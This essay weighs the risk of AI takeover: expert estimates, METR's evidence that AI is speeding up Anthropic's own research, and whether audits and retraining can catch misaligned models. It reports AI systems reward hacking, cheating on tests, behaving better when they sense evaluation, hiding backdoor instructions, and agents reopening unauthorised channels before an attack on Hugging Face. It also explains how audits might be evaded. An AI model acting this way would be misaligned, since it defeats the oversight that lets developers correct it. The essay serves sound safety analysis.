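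In the same podcast, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within twelve months if developers don't slow down. He thinks the risk of losing control in that time is nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers go at full speed. These figures are roughly consistent. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving, and a hasty arrival leads to takeover about half the time, the risk for the year is around 17%. Someone who accepts his view of control but sees only a 3% chance of superintelligence within the year would get 1.5%. Most of the disagreement about short-term risk could therefore be about how soon superintelligence will arrive.

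Hubinger's estimate of over 10%, from September 2026, often appears alongside Christiano's in accounts of a reversal in expert opinion. It appeared in the week when a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, as the Los Angeles Times reports. But Hubinger didn't say there that he had raised his estimate, so it tells us how worried he is, not that he has become more worried. The published figures also describe different events:

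| Who | What would happen | When | On what condition | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple | Human extinction from AI | Not given | No further progress on alignment | 5–8% | Transformer |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | None given | 25% | Transformer |
| Hubinger | Human extinction from AI | Within a decade | None given | Over 10% | Los Angeles Times |
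| Christiano | AI takeover | Not given | Fastest, easiest development | About 50% | Christiano |
| Christiano | Loss of control | Within a year | None given | Nearer 10% than 1% | Mowshowitz |

Christiano thinks that many people would probably die in a takeover or soon after it, but his estimate also covers takeovers that people survive. Dalrymple and Christiano therefore disagree by less than the gap between 5% and 50% suggests. Dalrymple is the only one of the four with estimates here from before and after a change of mind, and his estimate fell.

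### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Garriga-Alonso's case for optimism assumes that progress will stay smooth enough for developers to keep correcting their mistakes. One way to check this is to track the time horizons of AI models, as estimated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. By METR's old estimate, time horizons doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's early 2026 update, put the newer rate at about tenfold a year. It also predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

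Fast growth alone doesn't make a sudden takeoff likely, because it may only reflect more money and chips. It would be more worrying if AI were causing the acceleration, since each improvement in AI would then bring the next one sooner. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this, which the company crosses when it observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up.

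Anthropic reported a smaller effect until the autumn. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the factor at 1.5 or more, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz). Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

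Newer measurements are higher. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. Its best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the speed-up on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but said this number was very uncertain.

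On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. Zinner notes that the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The September figure therefore doesn't prove that nothing of the kind is happening, but nobody has established a twofold acceleration beyond doubt.

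Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of what drives the speed-up would give other companies a road map. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating. METR depends on AI companies for access but doesn't take payment from them, and in May it publicly criticised Anthropic's case on the risks of automated research as inadequately supported.

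Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two limits of the measurement that METR itself gives. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional. The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump and otherwise no change of pace, but the scores of unreleased models ruled this out.

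A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its report, treats AI capability as the product of training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from two to four and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, with algorithmic progress depending on the square root of each, then tripling that progress with labour alone takes nine times as much labour.

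Cotra allows for uncertainty and gets a range of four to nine. She then raises her guess to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, which METR regards as very weak evidence, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. The polls' rough match with Cotra's guess therefore adds little support for it.

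Cotra's headline conclusion is that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her arithmetic also shows what would have to happen. In the simple version with equal contributions, speeding up overall progress by a factor of s takes a labour increase of

(2s − 1)².

This gives 9 times the research labour for a doubling of pace, 49 times for a fourfold pace and 361 times for a tenfold pace, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Each further increase in pace needs a much larger increase in labour than the one before. Whether labour grows that much depends on how much useful work each new generation of AI adds. Companies can run as many copies of an AI researcher as their chips allow, so a 361-fold increase isn't absurd. But the copies would compete with experiments for computing power.

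In METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a model of this feedback and asked whether the effect could become strong enough to sustain itself. A twofold speed-up doesn't settle this, because a loop can add a good deal of speed and then level off. METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the assessment. According to Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote at the end of November that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to "in the near future".

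Christiano points to mathematics as a precedent, arguing that AI systems produced more advances there in October 2026 than people had made in the previous decade. He asks what would happen if machine learning went the same way, though he grants that it is messier and depends more on computing power, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). The comparison is suggestive, but a mathematician can often check a proof without running anything, whereas testing a new way of training a model may take a long and expensive experiment.

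METR's findings don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will spread slowly through the economy. But slow adoption elsewhere does little to hold back a company that uses its own models, some of them unreleased, to build the next ones. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy as a whole even if a small number of laboratories produce dangerously capable systems within a few years.

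Speed matters for Garriga-Alonso's argument even if no model is much more capable than the one before. Suppose that developers need six months to find and repair a serious fault in a model. They can finish before the next generation if one arrives every year, but if one arrives every two months, the faulty model may have helped to build three successors by then. In her account of METR's findings in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez writes that each round of self-improvement leaves less time to verify that a model is safe before it starts work on the next.

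## Whether misaligned AI can be corrected by trial and error

More time to check a model helps only if the checks find its serious faults and the developer can then fix them. Optimists about alignment expect both, so they think developers will solve alignment the way engineers solve most problems, by making mistakes and learning from them. MIRI's researchers think trial and error works only until someone builds a system that could defeat humanity. This dispute accounts for much of the disagreement about how tractable sudden takeover is.

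### Why developers might get many tries

Garriga-Alonso thinks developers can survive their mistakes because models improve in small steps and no single model gains decisive power. Leike takes a similar view of the work at Anthropic, and told Transformer that developers can adapt their safeguards gradually as their models change. A safety method that works on one model then only has to work on a slightly more capable one, and if it fails, the damage should be small enough to repair.

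In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, Garriga-Alonso proposes using each aligned model to help supervise and align the next. He expects this to be fairly easy because models have already learned a concept of good behaviour from human writing, and later training only has to push them towards it.

Garriga-Alonso also cites an experiment by Apollo Research in which a language model acting as a stock trader received an insider tip while its managers pressed it for results, and made the illegal trade. The rate of misbehaviour fell to nearly 0% when the researchers added instructions that strongly discouraged such conduct, and rose to nearly 100% when the instructions strongly encouraged it. He concludes that the model was trying to do what it thought its managers wanted. He also cites Cundy and Gleave (2025), who built a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity and used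 it to reward honesty in training. The rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. The detector kept working throughout training, although the researchers never updated it and the model could have learned to fool it.

Both results are encouraging, but a fifth of the lies remained, and a model that obeys clear instructions can still do harm in situations where nobody thought to give it any. Garriga-Alonso also wrote that reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its trainers did not intend, was milder than he had expected and declined with every release. That claim, made before the Hugging Face incident, has held up worse than the rest of his case.

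Other researchers have become more optimistic about the technical problem without concluding that the world is safe. Alex Turner, who recently resigned from Google DeepMind over its military contract, told the podcaster Liron Shapira that in late 2021 he put the chance of doom at 80–85% if anyone developed human-level AI. Turner says technical alignment has since gone "pretty awesome", but he also says companies are developing AI too quickly, and he won't call their work safe development.

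### Catching a fault and training again

Developers might not need to get alignment right on any particular attempt if they can tell when they have got it wrong. Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers*, from the time of its Claude 3.7 model, is based on this idea. The developer trains a model and audits it with many different methods, such as inspecting its internal workings or trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit turns up a warning sign, the developer looks for a rough cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary and tries again. Once a model passes, people keep monitoring it in use and return to looking for the cause if they see a serious warning sign.

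Anthropic gives a small example from its own work. It audited partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found reward hacking on coding tasks, and partly fixed it by adjusting the training.

The plan assumes that the loop will end after fairly few attempts and that a model that passes the audits is very likely to be aligned. The second assumption is much harder to check. Suppose that 60% of training attempts produce an aligned model, 38% produce a misaligned model that the audits catch, and 2% produce a misaligned model that they miss. If the developer retrains until a model passes, the chance that this model is misaligned is 2 in 62, or about 3%. Now suppose alignment is harder, and the shares are 10%, 88% and 2%. The chance rises to 2 in 12, or about 17%, even though the audits catch a larger share of the misaligned models. A developer who needed eight attempts should therefore trust the result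 less than one who needed two.

That happens even if repeated testing doesn't make the tests less reliable. Anthropic warns that it may make them less reliable, because each round of adjustment slightly favours models that can evade the audits. A developer with good versions of all the proposed audits might be able to run the loop thousands of times without weakening them much, but with only two or three audits and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could be too many.

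### The first critical try

Audits show how an AI behaves while people can still stop it, and MIRI objects that this may be a poor guide to what it does once they can't. Watching someone play a board game, when they know you are watching, won't tell you whether they would abuse real power. MIRI argues that behaving well until an opportunity arises is such an obvious strategy that any superintelligence would think of it. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, though critical of MIRI, illustrates the problem well. An AI might one day prefer to replace people with puppets that are easier to please, but no training environment offers that option, so rewards in training can't teach the AI to reject it.

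Yudkowsky argues that the difficulty remains even if progress is slow. In the LessWrong comments on MIRI's essay, he imagines a city raising a dragon. Whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to mature, at some point it first becomes able to burn the city down, and its keepers have experience only with a weaker animal. He argues that raising a hundred dragons with a hundred owners doesn't help either, because the owners still have to apply what they learned from dragons that couldn't destroy the city to dragons that can.

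Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepts that this step exists but not that it will probably go wrong. He argues that a change in conditions is not enough reason to expect failure, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that a safety method will fail, he says, one has to identify something about the ability to take over that would make it fail. He does share the concern about an AI that is already working against its developers, because whether they see the problem then depends closely on whether the AI could get away with a takeover.

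Yudkowsky answers with a rough count. If two dozen things change between systems that can't take over and systems that can, and developers have seen early signs of twelve and imagined another six, the remaining six will surprise them. He also doubts that even two-thirds of the solutions developers work out on safe systems would hold up on dangerous ones, and thinks two-thirds would not be enough.

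He made up these numbers to illustrate the point, and the result depends heavily on whether a single failure is fatal. If survival requires all 24 solutions to work, and each has a 97% chance of working, the chance that they all do is only 48%. Anthropic's audits differ because only one has to catch a misaligned model. Six independent audits that each catch half of all misaligned models would miss only one in 64. But the audits may not be independent, since a model that can recognise when people are testing it might pass all six for the same reason.

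Developers might also be able to choose an easier critical try. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that people need only build an aligned AI that can replace human researchers, and that this AI could then solve whatever problems remain. People would then never have to align a superintelligence themselves, but they would still need to know that the AI was doing the research honestly and well.

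### Faults that no test can find

A small calculation helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose each round of testing and repair catches any given fault with probability p, but a share h of faults can't be detected by any of the tests. After n rounds, the share of the original faults that remain is

h + (1 − h)(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one half, the results are:

| Rounds of testing | Faults left if none are hidden | If 1% are hidden | If 5% are hidden |
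|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.5% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 4.1% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 20 | Almost none | 1.0% | 5.0% |

When 5% of faults are hidden, the first ten rounds remove nearly all the faults that testing can ever remove, and another ten remove almost none. The developer can't tell this from the test results, because the number of faults that the tests catch halves with each round in all three cases. A good record of repairs therefore gives very little information about h.

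Whether a hidden share of 5% is tolerable depends on how many serious faults the system starts with. If it starts with 20, and each has an independent 5% chance of being undetectable, there is a 64% chance that at least one is undetectable. If the chance for each is 0.5%, the figure is about 10%. The hidden faults may also be the worst ones, if Shlegeris is right that an AI working against its developers has a reason to conceal exactly the faults that matter for a takeover.

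Garriga-Alonso argues that h is close to zero for now. Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and people can read it. He says that models aren't yet smart enough to hide a plot in that reasoning unless someone trains them to, and that nobody has seen one plotting to take over the world. This is fair evidence about models that reason in readable text. It is weaker evidence about later models, because they may well become able to conceal a plan at about the same time as they become able to carry it out.

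More broadly, Anthropic says it knows of essentially no case where a model became misaligned by accident in a way that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. But a fault that no test can find comes to light only when it does damage, so we would expect a clean record until then, whatever the true value of h. The record is still some evidence, because millions of people use these models, and ordinary use would expose many of the faults that testers missed. But ordinary use would not expose a fault that appears only when a model has a real chance to seize power.

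The people who run these audits don't claim to have dealt with that case. Hubinger agrees with Leike that current models are not yet the hard test. According to Transformer, he thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than humans, and that nobody has yet seen how well today's methods would work on it. Anthropic's essay likewise limits its plan to early systems of roughly human ability. It predicts that the plan's main assumptions will start to fail once systems are substantially superhuman at reasoning, partly because such systems might find ways past the audits that no human tester would think of.

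### The comparison with aviation safety

Engineers make some very dangerous machines safe by trial and error. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker used aviation as his model when he criticised *AI 2040*, a proposal to pause AI at a high level of ability and use it for alignment research before going further. Decker says there is no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. When engineers find that metal fatigue brought down a plane, they require inspections for it. They also test parts in advance and build in redundancy. Decker says they would use the same methods if somebody invented flying saucers, and he expects the same to be true of AI.

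Scott Alexander replied with a parable on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in September 2026. Decker falls into Hell, where slow-witted demons put him to work and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. Eventually he stops doing either. Encouraged, the demons plan to make ten million clones of him and his friends, enough to outnumber the demons a thousand to one, and to give the clones superhuman strength. Decker asks whether they are worried about a revolt. They reply that beatings have solved every problem so far and that they will deal with new problems as they arise.

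The parable is a good reply to the claim that past corrections guarantee future ones. It is weaker as evidence about AI. Decker wanted his freedom before he met the demons, and their beatings change only what he does, whereas training shapes an AI's aims from the beginning. The story shows what could happen if training leaves a contrary aim in place, but not how often that happens.

It does, however, complicate the argument from human writing. Garriga-Alonso is reassured by how humanlike the models are. But people often behave well only when supervised, and human writing is full of examples. A model could learn this behavior from its training data along with kindness.

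Alexander asks whether AIs are more like aeroplanes or people, and takes his evidence from the run-up to the Hugging Face incident. In June, OpenAI closed an unauthorised channel between its agents without understanding what the agents were doing, and in July the agents found a better one. Metal fatigue doesn't adapt to inspections in this way. Decker could fairly respond that air accident investigators would have insisted on finding the cause in June, so OpenAI failed partly because it didn't do trial and error properly.

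### Planted faults and attempted repairs

Researchers can study hidden faults by building model organisms, which are models with a deliberately planted fault, and seeing whether other people can find or remove it. Hubinger, quoted in Transformer, writes that the method is powerful because it gives researchers a testing ground for iteration. Because the researchers know the fault is there, they can also tell when a test has missed it.

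In an auditing study that Anthropic published in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this objective. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. The fourth team failed; it could only chat with the model and had no access to its internals or training data. These results support using several kinds of audit, and suggest that outsiders who can only chat with a model are poorly placed to judge it. Anthropic's earlier *Sleeper Agents* study was less reassuring, because a model with secret instructions did not reveal them during its evaluations.

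An obvious limitation of planted faults is that people designed them. Anthropic recommends asking expert teams to build misaligned models that can survive every audit, but notes that the teams' failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because the range of possible misaligned models is so large.

Other researchers have tried to repair faults that arose in ordinary training. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported a method for reducing covert misbehaviour, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's models to consider written principles against such conduct before acting. The o3 model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test that the training had not covered.

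That is a fall of more than thirtyfold, but part of it may not be real. The models often noted in their reasoning that someone seemed to be testing them, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. So they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models getting better at recognising tests. If so, misconduct in real use would have fallen by less than the measured rate, and the gap between the two rates would be part of the hidden share.

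Repairs can also create hidden faults. Wiblin, introducing Christiano's lectures, notes that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Suppose no faults are hidden at the start, but one in twenty repairs makes a visible fault undetectable. After ten rounds, 5.1% of the faults remain, exactly as if 5% had been hidden initially. Christiano calls the existing fixes "promising but partial", which fits most of these results.

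A developer might also find in internal tests that a new model doesn't reliably keep to what it is authorised to do, and cancel the release. Optimists could fairly count that as a success for testing, but we would learn little from it about faults that tests miss. The developer could also still run the model internally, which is where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running.

### Letting AI systems do the repairs

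If trial and error works, AI systems might be able to do much of it, and there are already some signs of this. In *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), an automated agent reduced failures such as political bias with very little human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that AI agents did better than human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

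The most detailed trial, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems, one at a time. The problems included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). The agents tried to fix them in small models, mostly with two to seven billion parameters. For each problem, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods and sharing their results. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

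The agents tried to raise the score on three to five safety tests at once. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result).

A model that went from 40% to 70%, where 100% is perfect, would score one half. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so a method could not succeed by doing well on some tests and ignoring the others. They also kept one test for each problem hidden from the agents.

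On all ten problems, the leading method beat the untreated model on the hidden test. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, for the most part, to longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents targeted only one test, the improvement did not carry over, which is another reason to use many different tests.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest. The people could not test and improve their ideas, and the winning automated method was the best of about 150, so luck would have raised its score. The agents were still far cheaper, at about $4 an hour each compared with the $150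 an hour paid to each researcher.

The mitigation was also only partial. In two runs on sycophancy that Chen and colleagues used to test parts of their system, the complete version achieved only 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

The researchers then had a model align a slightly stronger one, which is closer to what laboratories would need in practice. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on the same kind of simulated audit that measured the result, whereas in the main experiment that audit had been an independent check. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the gains survive the extensive further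 training on other tasks that a commercial model would go through.

Chen and colleagues also confirmed cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The trial is good evidence that AI can speed up the repair of faults that people already know how to measure. In the calculation above, agents like these could raise p and make n very large at little cost. They do not change h, because an agent needs a test to measure its progress. The change of title reflects this limit. A version on Anthropic's blog was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title drops "reliably" and calls the failures "well-characterized".

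Much alignment research has no such test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider tasks where success is a matter of judgement and people struggle to check the work. They argue that even if no AI sabotages the research on purpose, automated researchers could produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, with a serious error that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A laboratory that wrongly believes it has found a solution will go ahead when it could have stopped if it had known it had failed. Cheap automated research could make such mistaken confidence more common.

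### How hard alignment might turn out to be

Since nobody knows the size of the hidden share, it makes sense to consider a range of possibilities. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, builds on an informal scale by Chris Olah of Anthropic. Each level names a technique that would be enough to align AI powerful enough to transform the world:

| Level | What would be enough |
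|---|---|
| 1 | Almost nothing, provided nobody trains the system towards bad goals |
| 2 | Careful training on human feedback |
| 3 | Adding feedback from AI systems, to cover unusual cases |
| 4 | AI tools that help people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided |
| 5 | The same, with AI systems researching better supervision |
| 6 | Supervision that also inspects the model's internal processes |
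| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI systems will generalise |
| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

Ordinary trial and error would work at the lowest three levels, because a developer could see what was wrong by watching the system. From level 4 on, a system may have learned to show its supervisors what they want to see, so good behaviour is no longer enough evidence that it is aligned. Developers could still learn from failures up to level 7, with better tools and at growing risk. At level 8, the dangerous behaviour appears too quickly or only after release, so people have to get alignment right in advance. The levels are unevenly spaced, and the author thinks the jumps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 are big.

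Garriga-Alonso's argument puts alignment near the bottom of the difficulty scale. Anthropic says its plan of repeated audits is mainly for problems of intermediate difficulty. Yudkowsky's argument that alignment must work on the first critical try belongs at level 8 or 9, not 10, because he says in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that he is not claiming alignment is impossible in principle.

The evidence so far does little to narrow this range. The Hugging Face incident is consistent with level 1, which allows for disasters when developers reward the wrong thing, as Christiano thinks OpenAI did. The August trial used AI researchers, as at level 5, but they worked on faults that show up in behaviour, so it would have gone well whether or not inspecting behaviour remains adequate later. Results from contained systems can't exclude level 8, because at that level the trouble starts only when containment is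 no longer possible.

This uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether a piece of safety work is useful. Training on human feedback would solve the problem at level 2, but at level 6 it would make a dangerous system more pleasant and easier to sell, and remove some of the signs that might have warned people about it.

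## How far effort and time would lower the risk of takeover

Leike is fairly optimistic about the technical problem of alignment, but he told Transformer that a solvable problem can still go unsolved, because people have to keep doing the work. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI professor, also thinks safe AI is possible, but he doubts that companies will build it without regulation. If they are right, the risk of takeover depends partly on whether governments and companies will pay for safety work and wait for the results.

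### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, quantifies this idea in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). It describes five plans, A to E, for five levels of political will. More political will gives developers more lead time, which is the time they can spend on safety before competition forces them to move on.

| Plan | Who has to be willing | Lead time | What people do with it |
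|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and keep the takeoff slow |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Make a focused effort on safety |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, then quickly hand over to AI systems |
| D | A small team inside a company | Less than in Plan C | Spend a limited amount of computing power on reducing the risk |

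Plan E has even less political will behind it than Plan D. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, and writes that "risk is very elastic to how much people try".

Lead time matters so much because people need it to learn how to check automated alignment research before AI systems take over the work. They would have about a decade under Plan A. Under Plan C, a company would have a few months, so it would be relying on this research before anyone had learned to check it well, and Greenblatt expects the result might be "janky".

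### What a tenfold range means

Going from Plan E to Plan A would lower the risk from 75% to 7%, a reduction of about 91%. That is much larger than Jones assumed in his baseline case, where spending could remove at most half of the risk.

However, that is what governments and companies could achieve together, and we can't infer much from it about what one more researcher or dollar would achieve. To turn it into a solvability score, we would need to know how many times effort doubles between the two plans, which nobody knows. Suppose each doubling removes the same share of the remaining risk. That share would be about 21% if Plan A takes a thousand times the effort of Plan E (about ten doublings), and about 11% if it takes a million times the effort (about twenty). Both are at least as high as Kwa's baseline of 10%, so on these assumptions takeover is a fairly tractable problem.

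Political will doesn't really come in doublings, though, because half of a treaty with China might achieve almost nothing. Most people working on the problem can only make a better plan slightly more likely. If a campaign of a thousand people moved one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A, the risk would fall by 0.68 percentage points, an average of about one in 150,000 per campaigner.

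The estimates are also one person's judgement. They describe different situations, so the gap between them isn't due to effort alone. Governments might cooperate only after AI systems had done something frightening, which would suggest that alignment is hard. In that case, effort lowers the risk by more than the gap indicates. If governments instead cooperate because they are unusually competent, some of the reduction would come from their general competence.

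Dalrymple puts the risk of extinction at 5–8%, assuming no further progress on alignment. This is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's view that it would take a decade of international effort to get the risk of takeover down to 7%. If most takeovers would end in extinction, even a perfect safety programme could lower the risk by only 5–8 percentage points on Dalrymple's view, compared with up to 68 on Greenblatt's. People may disagree about the value of more effort because they disagree about what would happen without it.

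In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argues that there is a real chance of avoiding takeover even if the groups working on the problem hardly grow. He contrasts this with talk of a "plan", which he says suggests that people will almost certainly fail unless several unlikely things all go right. His view is compatible with Greenblatt's figures, since a 75% risk under Plan E still leaves a 25% chance of avoiding takeover.

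Karnofsky therefore prefers a playbook of four kinds of work, each of which improves the odds on its own: alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and AI projects that are both successful and careful. He admits that many of his readers think such projects do more harm than good. Anthropic is the obvious example, and much of the argument in late 2026 was about whether it was careful enough.

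Even Plan A falls far short of Russell's standard. He says companies need to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. If the public would accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, Plan A's 7% risk is 70,000 times too high. Greenblatt's numbers are a reason to try hard, but a regulator who took Russell's view would still not let anyone go ahead at the end of Plan A.

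### What Anthropic's measures would achieve

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* Companies would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards, with limited antitrust exemptions so that they could talk to each other. Governments would then seek a global agreement, particularly with China. Amodei thinks the extra time is worth having only if companies use it, and he wants them to spend it on better operations, alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

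In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, at the end of November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from data, from November to January. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company had also moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, and had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

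Anthropic also began experimenting with waiting periods. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff may not use that model to research future ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend it. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it slows the loop in which each model helps build the next.

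Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, has estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median delays from the group's model of AI progress:

| Length of waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
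| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Delaying pretraining does much less. In the same model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six-week delay, so the company loses little progress. A waiting period applies again to every new AI model, so the lost time adds up.

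The figures for waiting periods are uncertain and probably generous. The estimate for the 60–90-day rule assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland's group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, so it has some reason to find his measures inadequate, although it rates the waiting periods as promising.

*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He is measuring what Anthropic gives up, and six weeks is a large part of its lead over its rivals. Lifland is measuring how much time the world gains, which is almost none because the rivals go on working. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

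On Greenblatt's scale, these voluntary measures look like the beginning of Plan C, in which a leading company uses its lead to work on safety. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would require government action, as in Plan B, but would gain only about as much time as Plan C. The government would need a waiting period several times longer to gain the one to three years of Plan B.

### Promises and laws

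Companies don't always keep voluntary commitments in full. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that they have let evaluators in but held back some of the promised access, because even a company with good intentions has intellectual property to protect. Anthropic's redactions of METR's report fit this pattern. Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

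He therefore wants laws requiring companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or an internal training run.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that the regulator would become a single point of failure. He complains that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and use them to keep competitors out. Lifland partly agrees. He thinks officials will have to make contested decisions while the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped, but he would still rather the government make them than companies that profit from going ahead.

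Mowshowitz worries that the rules might be too easy to satisfy, and he doesn't see how a law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. A waiting period seems harder to game, because an inspector can check a date more easily than a safety argument. There could still be disputes about which models count as new and what counts as safety work.

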